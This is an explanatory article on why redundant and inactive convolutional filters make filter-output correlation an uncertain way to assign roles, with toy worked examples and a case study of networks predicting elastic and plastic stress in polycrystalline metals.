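# Redundant convolutional filters and the use of filter-output correlation to attribute function

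## Filters, their outputs and what it means to give one a role

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model for data laid out on a grid, such as a photograph, a medical scan or a map of the crystals in a piece of metal. It makes predictions by sliding small arrays of numbers across the input and combining the results. Each array, together with the output it produces, is called a filter, though many papers say channel, unit or kernel instead. A layer may have three filters or several hundred. Training sets the numbers in them, so nobody decides in advance what any one filter will respond to, and people who work with these networks often want to find out afterwards. An engineer whose network predicts the stress in a metal under load might want to know whether one filter matters while the metal can still spring back and another once it has begun to deform permanently.

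It is hard to give filters roles because several filters in a layer of a trained network often produce nearly the same output, and some produce no output at all. Researchers have still tried, and one simple way is to correlate each filter's output with the network's prediction over many inputs. What an engineer can learn from such a correlation depends on what the filter computes, as a very small example can show.

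### From a patch of input to a prediction

Take an image two pixels high and four pixels wide, where each number is a brightness:

```
5  2  2  4
3  3  0  1
```

Let the filter's array of weights, its kernel, be [1, −1]. At each position the network multiplies the kernel's numbers by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The first patch is (5, 2), which gives 1 × 5 + (−1) × 2 = 3. The kernel fits at three positions in each row, so the full result is:

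```
3  0  −2
0  3  −1
```

This kernel is a standard example that also appears in *Convolutions for Images*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Its output is zero wherever two neighbouring pixels are equal, so it marks vertical edges. Most filters also add a constant, the bias, at every position, but here it is zero.

The textbook then shows how to learn the kernel from data. The program starts from random weights, compares the filter's output with the desired output, and makes small corrections over ten rounds. One run ended at about [1.04, −0.93] and another, in a different software library, at about [0.99, −0.99]. This exercise is easier than real training because it supplies the output the filter should have. In an ordinary network, training compares only the final prediction with the truth, so it constrains each filter's output only loosely.

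After the multiplication and adding, most networks apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that sets every negative value to zero and leaves the rest alone. The result is the filter's feature map:

```
3  0  0
0  3  0
```

Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the whole step as f = max(wᵀx, 0), where x is the patch and w holds the kernel's weights. In deeper layers, the patch comes from the feature maps of the layer below. For data on an irregular mesh, a graph network uses a cell and its neighbours instead of a patch.

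The ReLU has made this filter one-sided. It now responds to falls in brightness from left to right and ignores rises. A second filter with the kernel [−1, 1] does the opposite, and its feature map for the same image is:

```
0  0  2
0  0  1
```

Global average pooling then reduces each feature map to its average over all positions, called the pooled feature. The first filter's pooled feature is 6/6 = 1, and the second's is 3/6 = 0.5. Pooling discards location, so the first filter's pooled feature would still be 1 if its two edges were elsewhere in the image.

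The last part of the network, the readout, turns the pooled features into a prediction. Lin and his co-authors, who proposed global average pooling as a replacement for the usual dense layers at the end of a network, gave each category its own feature map and used the average directly as that category's score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used a weighted sum of the pooled features, and described each weight as the importance of its feature for the category in question. Suppose the readout of the toy network is

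y = 4F₁ − 2F₂ + 1,

where F₁ and F₂ are the two pooled features. The prediction for the image above is then 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. Some networks have more elaborate readouts, with further non-linear layers or a component that predicts a whole curve over time.

### Covariance and correlation over a set of inputs

A single image cannot show how a filter's output varies. Here are the values for the image above and three others of the same size:

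| Image | F₁ | F₂ | Prediction y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |

The covariance of F₁ and y measures whether the two rise and fall together. For each image, F₁'s deviation from its mean of 2 is multiplied by y's deviation from its mean of 6, and the covariance is the average of these products. The four products are 2, 0, 3 and 0, so the covariance is 1.25. Covariance has the drawback of depending on units, so doubling a filter's weights would double its covariance with the same prediction.

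Pearson correlation removes that dependence by dividing by the two standard deviations:

r = cov(F, y) / (s_F · s_y).

The result always lies between −1 and 1. For F₁ it is about 0.94, and for F₂ about 0.65. Textbook versions of the formula, such as the one in OpenStax's *The Correlation Coefficient r*, divide by n − 1 instead of n, which doesn't change r as long as the standard deviations also use n − 1.

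Filter-output correlation is Pearson's r between one filter's pooled feature and the network's prediction, computed over a set of inputs. It uses the network's prediction, not the true answer, so a network that predicts badly can still have filters with high correlations. The sliding operation inside a convolutional layer is strictly a "cross-correlation", as noted in the online textbook, but this is unrelated to Pearson's r.

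### Three meanings of "what does this filter do?"

The question is ambiguous, and it is easy to answer one version of it with evidence that bears on another.

People often want to know which inputs excite a filter. The answer describes how the filter's output depends on the input, but not how that output affects the rest of the network. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a good explanation of this kind as one that approximates the function from inputs to the filter's activation, and treats explanations based on the filter's effect on the network's output as a separate kind. A well-known example is *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), in which Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each filter, they marked the image regions where its output was in its top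 1 per cent and compared those regions with the areas that a separate model had labelled with 1,825 visual concepts. One filter matched airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar". On a different dataset, a threshold on that filter's peak output separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

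Knowing where a filter responds does not fully establish what it responds to. Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding of Kernels in CNN Models by Suppressing Irrelevant Visual Features* that a single image patch has a colour, a texture and a shape, any of which may cause the response. They alter the image so that the chosen filter's output stays the same while the outputs of all the other filters in the layer fall towards zero. Whatever remains visible is then specific to that filter.

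Filter-output correlation measures how a filter's output varies with the prediction, which is a separate question from what excites the filter. It is easy to compute, since it only requires recording the filter's output and the prediction for each input and then calculating Pearson's r. Studies of what excites a filter also use Pearson's r, and in tests by Oikarinen et al. it was one of only five metrics out of 18 to pass both sanity checks. But there the second variable is the presence of a concept in the input, so a filter's output can correlate strongly with the presence of airplanes and still have little to do with the prediction.

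One can also ask how the prediction changes when a filter is removed, meaning that its output is set to zero and the rest of the network is left alone. Bau and his co-authors tested this too, without retraining. From the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer, they removed four that responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Removing the 20 most important filters for ski resorts reduced it to 53.5 per cent, close to chance, while accuracy over all scenes barely changed.

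In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from neuroscience. A filter's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. Activations reflect only the receptive field, so a researcher who starts from activations has to remove or perturb something to demonstrate causal influence. Melander and colleagues add that a strongly active filter may reduce the output.

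The second filter in the toy network is such a filter. It responds to rises in brightness, and its weight in the readout is −2, so removing it raises the prediction for all four images (from 4 to 5 for the first). Its correlation with the prediction is still 0.65, and a researcher might therefore suppose that it raises predictions. The correlation is positive only because F₂ tends to be high when F₁ is high, and F₁ has the larger weight.

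### Redundant and inactive filters

A filter is redundant if the outputs of other filters in its layer are enough to reproduce its own output, exactly or nearly. If we add a third filter with the kernel [2, −2] to the toy network, its feature map is always exactly double that of the first filter, so it adds no information. A filter can also be redundant without being a scaled copy of another filter, for example if its output always equals the sum of two other filters' outputs.

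Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) count redundant filters in *Frivolous Units*. They record every filter's output over a dataset and find the largest set of filters whose outputs are linearly independent, meaning that no filter's output is a weighted sum of the others'. The size of that set is the rank of the matrix of recorded outputs, and the remaining filters are redundant. Their experiments use a looser version that tolerates small deviations. The rank determines how many filters are redundant but not which ones. For example, if two filters have the kernels [1, −1] and [2, −2], either could be counted as redundant. The paper also distinguishes redundancy from prunability, which is whether the network's output stays about the same when a filter is removed, and shows that a network can have more of one without more of the other.

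An inactive filter outputs zero for every input in the data. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 10 and the first filter has a bias of −10. The difference between two pixels never exceeds 10, so the sum never exceeds zero and the ReLU always outputs zero. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) defines inactive filters specifically over the training set and explains why they tend to stay inactive. When a filter's output is stuck at zero, training makes little or no change to its weights, so it has difficulty recovering. Strictly, an inactive filter is also redundant, since zeros are easy to reproduce, but it causes different problems and deserves its own name.

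Both kinds of filter complicate all three questions. A description of what excites [1, −1] fits [2, −2] equally well, and nothing excites an inactive filter. The two kernels also have the same correlation with the prediction, because r does not depend on scale. For an inactive filter, r is undefined because the formula divides by a standard deviation of zero. A readout containing 4F₁ and one containing 2F₁ + F₃ (where F₃ is the third filter's pooled feature) give identical predictions, but removing the first filter changes the prediction twice as much in the 4F₁ readout.

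*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this last difficulty. It distinguishes how closely a filter is related to the task from whether other filters in the same layer can supply its function once it is removed. Removing a highly predictive filter may hurt performance less than removing a less predictive one, if several other filters carry information that overlaps with the first and none carries information that overlaps with the second.

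### The central claim and the proposed method

Jones, Safta and Frankel (2022), in *Deep learning and multi-level featurization of graph representations of microstructural data*, write that "the redundancy that is common in NNs [neural networks] confounds interpretation". They worked at Sandia National Laboratories on networks that predict how a material responds to heat or load from an image of its internal structure. The remark is an aside in a methods section. They support it by inspecting the filters of a few trained models, and they ran no experiment that varied redundancy to measure its effect on interpretation. The claim still follows almost directly from the arithmetic above, but how much it matters in practice is an open question.

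In response, they left out some of the dense layers that an earlier version of their network had placed after the pooled features, so that fewer layers would separate a filter from the prediction. They then computed the correlation between each pooled feature and the predicted output over a set of simulated samples. For a polycrystalline metal under increasing strain, the network predicts a stress at each level of strain, so each filter has a curve of correlations. The curve is meant to show in which regimes of material behavior, such as elastic deformation or plastic flow, a filter is most active. They also checked whether each filter ever produced a non-zero output over the samples, which directly tests for inactive filters.

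The correlation is the same r as in the toy example and has the same limits. The calculation doesn't remove filters or merge duplicates, so any redundancy in the trained network is still there when a researcher reads the curves.

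## A case study: matching filters to elastic and plastic loading in polycrystals

Jones and colleagues tried filter-output correlation on the stretching of a metal until it deforms permanently, a process whose stages engineers already know well. The metal is a polycrystal, made of many small crystals called grains, each with its own orientation. Their network takes a map of these orientations and predicts the average stress in the sample as the strain grows. They posted a preprint in 2022 and published the paper in *Computational Mechanics* in July 2023.

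### Elastic and plastic regimes

Strain is the change in a sample's length divided by its original length, and stress is the force it carries per unit of area. At small strains a metal is elastic, meaning that stress rises in proportion to strain and the metal returns to its original shape when the load is removed. Permanent, or plastic, deformation begins at the yield strength, after which stress usually rises much more slowly with strain. In *AI Meets Plasticity*, Bakhshan, Farshbaf and colleagues (2026) attribute plastic deformation to slip, in which planes of atoms slide past one another. Line-shaped defects called dislocations make slip easier, while obstacles such as the boundaries between grains hinder it.

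Orientation affects both the elastic and the plastic response, but through different mechanisms. In the elastic regime, a single crystal is stiffer in some directions than in others. Frankel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the mechanical response of oligocrystals with deep learning*, simulated a steel whose elastic constants imply a stiffness of about 94 gigapascals along the edge of the crystal's cubic cell and about 300 along its diagonal. After yield, the response depends on how the load lines up with the planes on which atoms can slide. Each simulated grain has 12 such slip systems, and the rate of slip on each one grows with the 20th power of the shear stress acting along it. A 10 per cent rise in that stress makes slip almost seven times faster, so a well-aligned grain can go from hardly slipping to slipping a great deal over a narrow range of load, while its neighbours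 may still be elastic.

The samples that are stiffest at the start therefore do not necessarily carry the most stress later. If a network's filters pick up different aspects of the grain structure, we can reasonably expect some to matter more before yield and others after it.

### Predicting an average from the grains

Homogenization is the prediction of a sample's average response from its internal structure. Engineers need it because a simulation of a whole component cannot follow every grain. Directly simulating one small sample takes a lot of computation, because the simulation must solve for the stress and strain everywhere inside it so that neighbouring grains still fit together as they deform.

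There are much cheaper estimates. Voigt's assumes that every grain undergoes the same strain, and averages the grains' stiffnesses C_g by their volume fractions v_g:

C_Voigt = Σ v_g C_g.

Reuss's assumes that every grain carries the same stress, and averages the inverses instead:

C_Reuss = (Σ v_g / C_g)⁻¹.

For a sample that is half grains of stiffness 94 and half grains of stiffness 300, the Voigt estimate is 197 and the Reuss estimate is 143. The real calculation uses tensors, since stiffness depends on direction. The true value lies between the two estimates, and Hill's estimate is their mean, here 170. Taylor and Sachs derived the corresponding estimates for plastic flow, again by assuming uniform strain or uniform stress.

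None of these estimates accounts for which grains are next to each other. That hardly matters in a large sample, where local differences average out, but it can matter in one with a few dozen grains or fewer. Frankel and colleagues compared the estimates with a convolutional network on simulated cubes of 7 to 24 grains. For elastic stiffness, Hill's estimate had a correlation of 0.988 with the simulated values, slightly better than the network's 0.974. Near yield, at a strain of 0.0018, the correlation was 0.91 for the network, 0.71 for Taylor's estimate and 0.68 for Sachs's. At a strain of 0.0030, well into plastic flow, the correlations were 0.76, 0.69 and 0.60, respectively.

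A simple average over orientations thus nearly determines the elastic response of these samples, but nothing so simple predicts their response once the grains begin to slip. In 2019 the network's predictions matched the simulated metal much less closely in the plastic regime, so a correlation curve past yield may describe the network better than it describes the metal.

### Three networks, three filters

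For the later study, Jones and colleagues used 12,000 two-dimensional samples, each on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. Each cell holds one number, the orientation angle φ of its grain. They compared three networks on these data.

The pixel CNN slides its kernels over the grid, much as the toy network of the previous section did. The full graph network treats every cell as a node and links it to its neighbours. Patel, Safta and Jones (2024) point out in *Equivariant graph convolutional neural networks for the representation of homogenized anisotropic microstructural mechanical response* that such a graph filter treats all neighbours at the same distance alike, so it cannot compute the toy filter's left-to-right difference. But it can compare a cell with the average of its neighbours, which is enough to mark grain boundaries running in any direction.

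The reduced graph network computes features on the original grid, pools them within each grain, and then convolves over a much smaller graph with one node per grain. Vlassis, Ma and Sun (2020), in *Geometric deep learning for computational mechanics Part I*, had already represented polycrystals this way, with an edge between any two grains that touch. They assigned each node quantities from a list that included the grain's volume, orientation, surface area and number of neighbours. They preferred this to extracting interpretable features from images, which they called "a complex and sometimes futile process". Bakhshan and colleagues report that grain graphs have since become common in the field.

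Hand-picked quantities have a known meaning. The reduced network has only part of this advantage. Each value belongs to a particular grain, but training determines the features at each node, so someone has to work out what they measure.

Each network in the comparison had three filters, far fewer than is typical in image recognition (the layer that Bau and his co-authors studied had 512). The readout therefore receives only three numbers describing a sample's grain structure. A researcher can plot all three filters, whereas showing only a selection can easily make a network look tidier than it is.

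Patel and colleagues left out dense layers, which would have made the effect of each filter harder to trace. An earlier graph network from the same group, which they used for comparison, had two convolutional layers with eight filters, then global pooling, then three dense layers. Each unit in a dense layer takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer below, so after three such layers a pooled feature can affect the prediction by many routes, some raising it and others lowering it. Even without dense layers, the filters' effects are not fully separate, because the readout has to combine all three features with the strain to produce a stress.

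### One correlation curve for each filter

The formula is Pearson's r from the previous section, with the prediction now depending on the strain ε:

r_a(ε) = cov(F_a, σ(ε)) / (s_F · s_σ(ε)).

Here F_a is the pooled feature of filter a and σ(ε) is the predicted average stress at strain ε. Each point on a filter's curve is the correlation, across all samples, between the filter's pooled feature and the predicted stress at one strain.

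Four made-up samples are enough to show the procedure. Stresses are in megapascals.

| Sample | F₁ | F₂ | Predicted stress at 0.1% strain | Predicted stress at 0.4% strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 165 | 305 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 170 | 290 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 185 | 320 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 180 | 305 |

As strain increases from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, the correlation falls from 0.85 to 0.32 for the first filter and rises from 0.42 to 0.95 for the second. If the correlations were plotted at more strains in between, the two curves would cross, and it would be natural to call the first filter "elastic" and the second "plastic".

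The network's input is the map of grains before loading, so a filter's pooled features for a given sample are the same at every strain. Changes in r come only from the predicted stresses, which rank the samples differently at 0.4 per cent strain than at 0.1 per cent, so a curve can move even if the network uses the filter in the same way at both strains.

### What the curves showed

In the curves plotted by Jones and colleagues, the filters change in importance at the transition from elastic to plastic behaviour. This is a qualitative result, read from a figure.

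The result is encouraging because the training data don't label strains as elastic or plastic. But the samples change rank around yield for physical reasons, and an accurate network has to reproduce that change. Any fixed measurement of the grain structure could therefore show a bend in its correlation at the same place, including one the network never computed, such as average grain size. The bend confirms that the predictions reflect the right physics, but further evidence is needed to show that the network relies on one filter before yield and another after it.

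Two of the full graph network's three filters matched two of the pixel CNN's, and the third was inactive. If two networks with different kinds of kernel learn the same two features, those features are more likely to reflect the metal than an accident of one training run. The match is a little surprising, since the pixel filters can distinguish left from right and the graph filters cannot. Apparently the shared features don't depend much on direction across the grid.

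How much such a match proves depends on how strong the correlations are. Suppose two features have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the same prediction. Their correlation with each other must then lie between

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If two filters' pooled features both correlate with the prediction at 0.95, they correlate with each other at 0.8 or more, so they are similar features. If both correlate with the prediction at 0.7, their correlation with each other can be as low as about −0.02, so they could be unrelated. Two filters can therefore have the same correlation curve and measure different things, unless the curve is close to 1 or −1 somewhere. Running both networks on the same samples and correlating the two filters' pooled features would directly test whether they are similar.

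The inactive filter is easier to interpret. The full graph network could use three features per sample but used only two, so two were enough for the accuracy it achieved. This doesn't show that two features describe the metal best, because training may have left the third filter stuck at zero, and a better solution with three active filters could exist.

In the reduced graph network, all three filters were active but looked redundant. This network, too, may have needed fewer than three features, but spread them over all three filters. If so, an inactive filter is more convenient for a researcher, who can discard it at once, whereas three overlapping filters give similar curves and no obvious way to tell what each contributes. The judgement that they overlap comes from inspection. Regressing each pooled feature on the other two, over the 12,000 samples, would measure the overlap.

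### A filter that resembles cos(2φ)

The filters' maps show what each filter computes from the orientations. One map was close to cos(2φ), where φ is the orientation angle in each cell.

It is sensible for a filter to compute cos(2φ), because two orientations can be nearly the same physically but have very different angles. If a half-turn leaves a crystal unchanged, a grain at 1 degree is almost identical to a grain at 179 degrees. The function cos(2φ) repeats every 180 degrees and gives both grains a value of about 0.999. It also gives the same value to φ and −φ, which are mirror images of each other about the axis from which φ is measured.

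The doubled angle is familiar from mechanics too. When a stress σ pulls along one axis, the part of it that acts perpendicular to a plane whose normal is tilted by φ is

σ cos²φ = σ(1 + cos 2φ)/2,

and the part that acts along the plane, the part that drives slip, is (σ/2) sin 2φ. Averaged over a sample, cos(2φ) is 1 if every grain lies at 0 degrees, −1 if every grain lies at 90 degrees, and about 0 if the orientations are random. The pooled feature of such a filter would be a measure of how strongly the grains line up with the axis.

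The resemblance is only a limited explanation. A cubic crystal seen along one edge of its cell looks the same after a quarter-turn, so 0 and 90 degrees are the same orientation, but cos(2φ) gives them opposite values. A function with this symmetry would repeat every 90 degrees, as cos(4φ) does. The problem is worse in three dimensions, where every orientation of a cubic crystal has 24 equivalent descriptions. Frankel and colleagues dealt with this by always choosing the description with the smallest rotation angle among those whose axis pointed into one particular octant. Some of what a filter computes may therefore reflect how the researchers chose to describe the orientations.

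Even a perfect match with cos(2φ) would show only what excites the filter. It would still let a researcher interpret the correlation curve as "alignment with the axis tracks the predicted stress in this regime" instead of "filter 2 tracks the predicted stress in this regime". The first statement is more useful, and a researcher can check it without the network by computing the average of cos(2φ) for each sample and correlating it with the simulated stress.

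### Two models without a common account

Jones and colleagues also compared two trained models, with root-mean-square errors of 0.0247 and 0.0340, and found no simple explanation of the filters that applied to both models. Their remark about redundancy is based partly on this finding.

The observation matters because engineers have little use for an account of what filters do if it holds for one training run and fails for the next. It is weaker as evidence about redundancy. The second model's error is 38 per cent higher than the first's, so the two may differ because training reached a worse solution in one of them. They may also differ because of their random starting weights, which would produce different filters even in a network with no redundancy. Two models are not enough to separate these explanations.

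More training runs would show whether the same two features recur, how often a filter ends up inactive, and whether the more accurate models resemble one another more than the less accurate ones do. Frankel and colleagues trained ten copies of their network from different random starts when they measured how its error fell with more data, and doing the same for the polycrystal networks would give ten sets of correlation curves to compare.

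### An earlier test with a known answer

The 2019 paper contains an experiment that bears on the same problem, and in one respect it is more informative, because the researchers knew which features the network ought to find. Frankel and colleagues generated random two-dimensional images of 10 to 28 triangular grains and gave each grain an orientation between 0 and 1. They then computed a stress from a formula of their own:

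σ = E(1 + α₁h₁ + α₂h₂)ε.

The hidden feature h₁ was the average orientation, and h₂ was the largest value of the Laplacian, which measures how sharply the orientation changes between neighbouring pixels. The researchers trained the network only on the images, strains and stresses. Its convolutional part fed dense layers that compressed each image into four learned features, which the researchers correlated with the hidden features.

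| | Learned feature 1 | Learned feature 2 | Learned feature 3 | Learned feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ (average orientation) | 0.83 | −0.09 | −0.93 | 0.90 |
| h₂ (largest Laplacian) | 0.29 | −0.18 | −0.39 | 0.41 |
| α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ | 0.82 | −0.16 | −0.95 | 0.94 |

Three of the four learned features follow the combination α₁h₁ + α₂h₂, one of them with its sign reversed. The remaining one does not follow anything very closely. The inequality above implies that the third and fourth features have a correlation of −0.79 or stronger, so they are largely redundant. No learned feature corresponds to h₂ alone.

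Networks of this kind still predicted the stress well, with test errors of around 0.01 or lower. In the formula, stress depends on the two hidden features only through their weighted sum, so a network can predict stress by computing that sum, and training does not push it to keep the features separate. These networks were therefore accurate without having one learned feature for each physical cause, even though the causes were real. In other runs, each hidden feature usually had a correlation above 0.9 with a learned feature.

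In this experiment, each feature's correlation curve is flat because the true stress at any fixed strain is a constant plus a positive multiple of the weighted sum, and neither the constant nor the multiple affects Pearson's r. The last row of the table therefore gives each feature's correlation with the true stress at every strain above zero. In real polycrystals, the mixture of features that determines the stress may change at yield. A network would then need at least two combined numbers, rather than one, to be accurate in both regimes. The two active filters of the full graph network are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

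The 2019 study differed in that its learned features came from dense layers, which the group later removed, and the researchers compared them with known causes instead of with the network's prediction. They noticed "considerable redundancy" in the architecture and tried to reduce it with an L1 penalty, which pushes small weights towards zero. Penalties between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ did not make the networks more accurate.

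### What the study leaves untested

Jones and colleagues did not remove any filters, which is the main gap in the polycrystal study. Their curves suggest that removing a filter that matters mainly in the elastic regime should harm the stress predictions more at small strains than after yield. With three filters, there are only seven ways to remove one or more, so the experiment would take little computation.

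The results would be harder to interpret for the reduced graph network because, as in the toy network, the effect of removing a redundant filter depends on the readout.

With only three filters and one angle per cell, it was possible to recognize cos(2φ) by eye, which would be much harder with dozens of filters and three-dimensional orientations. If the roles of filters remain unclear in a network this simple, they are unlikely to be clearer in a larger one of the same design. But only a few models were inspected, so the study cannot show how often this difficulty arises or whether a different number of filters would remove it.

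### Later work from the group

Patel and colleagues returned to polycrystals in 2024 with networks designed so that rotating the sample and the load together rotates the predicted stress in the same way. This removes some of the trouble with equivalent orientations. On simulated three-dimensional plastic loading, their two new networks had errors of 0.007 and 0.001, compared with 0.020 for an earlier graph network from the group.

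They also reduced redundancy directly. Their kind of convolution generates a very large number of possible terms, so they repeatedly deleted the least significant ones and retrained the network until its accuracy began to fall. The pruned network did much better than the full one on samples whose grains favoured one direction, although both had trained on samples with no favoured direction. This is evidence that redundancy can hurt a model's predictions on unfamiliar material. The paper does not examine the roles of individual filters, so it does not show whether the pruned network is easier to interpret.

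For future work, they propose reusing the convolutional layers of an elastic model in a plastic one, assuming that the features apparent in elastic deformation persist into at least the early stages of plastic flow. This can be reconciled with the correlation curves, in which filters change in importance at yield, if the same features remain useful throughout and only the readout's use of them changes. An experiment that froze the filters and retrained the readout for each regime could test this.

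## Why duplicate and inactive filters leave roles undetermined

### Splitting one filter's work between two copies

The overlap in the reduced graph network causes a problem that has little to do with metals and already appears in the toy network, whose readout was y = 4F₁ − 2F₂ + 1. Suppose we give its first filter an exact copy, with the same kernel [1, −1]. Both copies have the pooled feature F₁, so if their readout weights are a and a′, together they contribute

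aF₁ + a′F₁ = (a + a′)F₁.

As long as a + a′ = 4, the prediction stays the same for every possible image. Here are four ways to split the weight, with the predictions for the first image, where F₁ = 1:

| Readout weights | Prediction | Without the first copy | Without the second copy | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
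| 10 and −6 | 4 | −6 | 10 | 0 |

All four networks compute the same function, and both copies correlate at 0.94 with the prediction in every row. An engineer therefore cannot use the predictions or the correlations to determine which copy the network relies on. Removing one copy gives a clear result for a particular network, but the result differs from row to row, and in the last row it suggests that the second copy lowers predictions. The effect is the same in every row only when both copies are removed.

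A trained network has one particular split, but the training error depends only on the predictions, so other splits that give the same predictions fit the data equally well. A penalty on large weights can break the tie. If training penalizes the squares of the readout weights, the even split has the lowest penalty, at 8 compared with 16 for the weights 4 and 0. An L1 penalty on the same weights, similar to the one that Frankel and colleagues tried, is 4 for each of the first three rows, so it doesn't break the tie between them. In either case, the split results from the penalty or the random starting weights and isn't evidence about the task.

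A readout with several outputs allows more ways to divide the weights between duplicate filters. Suppose one output is the stress at a small strain and another is the stress after yield, and the two copies' weights must add up to 5 for the first output and 8 for the second. One copy could have weights of 5 and 0, and the other 0 and 8. If each filter were removed in turn, one would appear to matter only before yield and the other only after it. But the network would make exactly the same predictions if each copy had half of both weights, and then neither would specialize. The two filters would have identical correlation curves in both cases.

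An inactive filter's role is even less determined. Its readout weight can be any number, so a filter that is inactive on one set of samples can be important on another. The earlier inactive filter, with kernel [1, −1] and bias −10, could have a readout weight of 50 and still have no effect on images with brightness from 0 to 10. But if a new image had a pixel of brightness 15 next to one of 0, the filter would output 5 there and raise the prediction by about 42.

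### Redundant filters that a network cannot lose

The last row of the table is an example of one of the three constructions Casper and colleagues use to distinguish redundancy from prunability. They start with a narrow network whose last hidden layer has outputs u and readout weights θ, so the network's output is θᵀu. They then build networks twice as wide that compute exactly the same function.

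In one example, the layer's outputs are [u, u] and the readout weights are [θ, 0]. Half the units are redundant, and the half with zero weights is also prunable. In another, the weights are the same but the outputs are [u, v], where v is orthogonal to u, meaning their products average to zero over the data. The units in v are prunable because their readout weights are zero, but they are not redundant, because no weighted sum of the other units reproduces them.

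The remaining construction has outputs [u, u] and readout weights ½[θ + b, θ − b], where b is a large constant. The b terms cancel:

½(θ + b)ᵀu + ½(θ − b)ᵀu = θᵀu.

With θ = 4 and b = 16, the weights are 10 and −6, as in the table. Removing unit k from the second half shifts the output by ½(b − θ_k)u_k, which is 6 when u_k = 1. Increasing b can make this shift arbitrarily large, even though every unit has an exact duplicate.

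An engineer can still delete one of these copies safely by first adding its readout weight to the other's, since 10 + (−6) = 4. Merging like this always works when filters are redundant. A removal experiment leaves the other weights unchanged, so it tests prunability rather than redundancy. Removing a filter can therefore have a large effect even when other filters carry the same information, and a small effect even when the filter has no duplicate.

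### What spare filters can do

Spare filters can do more than duplicate other filters. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) worked out the possibilities for an idealized case in which a wide student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a smaller teacher network with no error. Under their assumptions, every student unit either helps to copy a teacher unit or belongs to a group whose contributions cancel. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) extended this list to networks with biases and to common activation functions, including ReLU. Both papers mainly concern dense layers, but Martinelli and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to convolutional layers if each filter counts as a unit.

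A unit contributes aσ(w·x + b), where σ is the activation function, b is now the bias and a is the readout weight. Stars mark the values for a teacher unit.

| Type | Kernels and biases | Readout weights | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate group | All equal to w\*, b\* | Sum to a\* | Same as the teacher unit |
| Zero group | Equal to one another, otherwise arbitrary | Sum to 0 | Nothing |
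| Constant unit | w = 0 | Any, if a bias or another constant unit compensates | The constant aσ(b) |
| Linear group | Some w, b and others −w, −b | Sum to 0 | A linear function of the input |
| Linear duplicate group | Some w\*, b\* and others −w\*, −b\* | Sum to a\* | The teacher unit plus a linear function |

The last two types need an activation function, such as ReLU, that is the sum of a linear part and a symmetric part. Another linear group in the same layer must cancel any unwanted linear function.

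Zero groups can mislead a researcher. If two identical filters have readout weights of 5 and −5, their contributions cancel, but removing either filter may change the predictions a great deal. Their shared kernel is arbitrary, so any correlation between their output and the prediction is accidental. Such pairs arise in training. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 student networks with ten units each to imitate a teacher network with four, and all 50 reached practically zero error. Of the 500 student units, 34 individually had a readout weight of zero, and 54 belonged to pairs that cancelled.

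A constant unit, like an inactive filter, has an undefined correlation with the prediction. When the student's error is small but nonzero, Martinelli and colleagues also find units whose switching point lies outside the range of the inputs. Such a ReLU unit is either inactive or always on, in which case its output is a linear function of its inputs.

Linear groups are the least obvious type, and the toy network contains a related pair. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The kernels [1, −1] and [−1, 1] compute opposite values of z, so F₁ − F₂ is the average fall in brightness from one pixel to the next. Within a row, these falls add up to the first pixel minus the last. The outputs of two edge detectors can therefore combine into a quantity that depends only on the outer columns of the image.

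This makes it possible to build a very different network with the same predictions. A filter with the kernel [1, 0] copies the left pixel of each patch, and one with [0, 1] copies the right pixel. Brightness is never negative, so the ReLU leaves both alone. If their pooled features are G₁ and G₂, then G₁ − G₂ = F₁ − F₂, and

4F₁ − 2F₂ + 1 = 4(F₁ − F₂) + 2F₂ + 1 = 4G₁ − 4G₂ + 2F₂ + 1.

For the first image, the new network gives 10 − 8 + 1 + 1 = 4, as before. It has no filter for falls in brightness, and none of its three filters is a weighted sum of the other two. The filter for rises in brightness remains, but its readout weight changes from −2 to +2. Removing this filter raises predictions in the original network and lowers them in the new one, even though its correlation with the prediction is 0.65 in both.

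### Reordering and rescaling

Even when a network has no spare filters, different weights can produce the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the weight changes that preserve a network's function. One can reorder the filters of a layer along with their readout weights, which gives six equivalent versions of a three-filter network. With ReLU, one can also multiply a filter's kernel and bias by any positive number and divide its readout weight by the same number. With batch normalization, which standardizes each filter's output, one can rescale the kernel without adjusting the readout.

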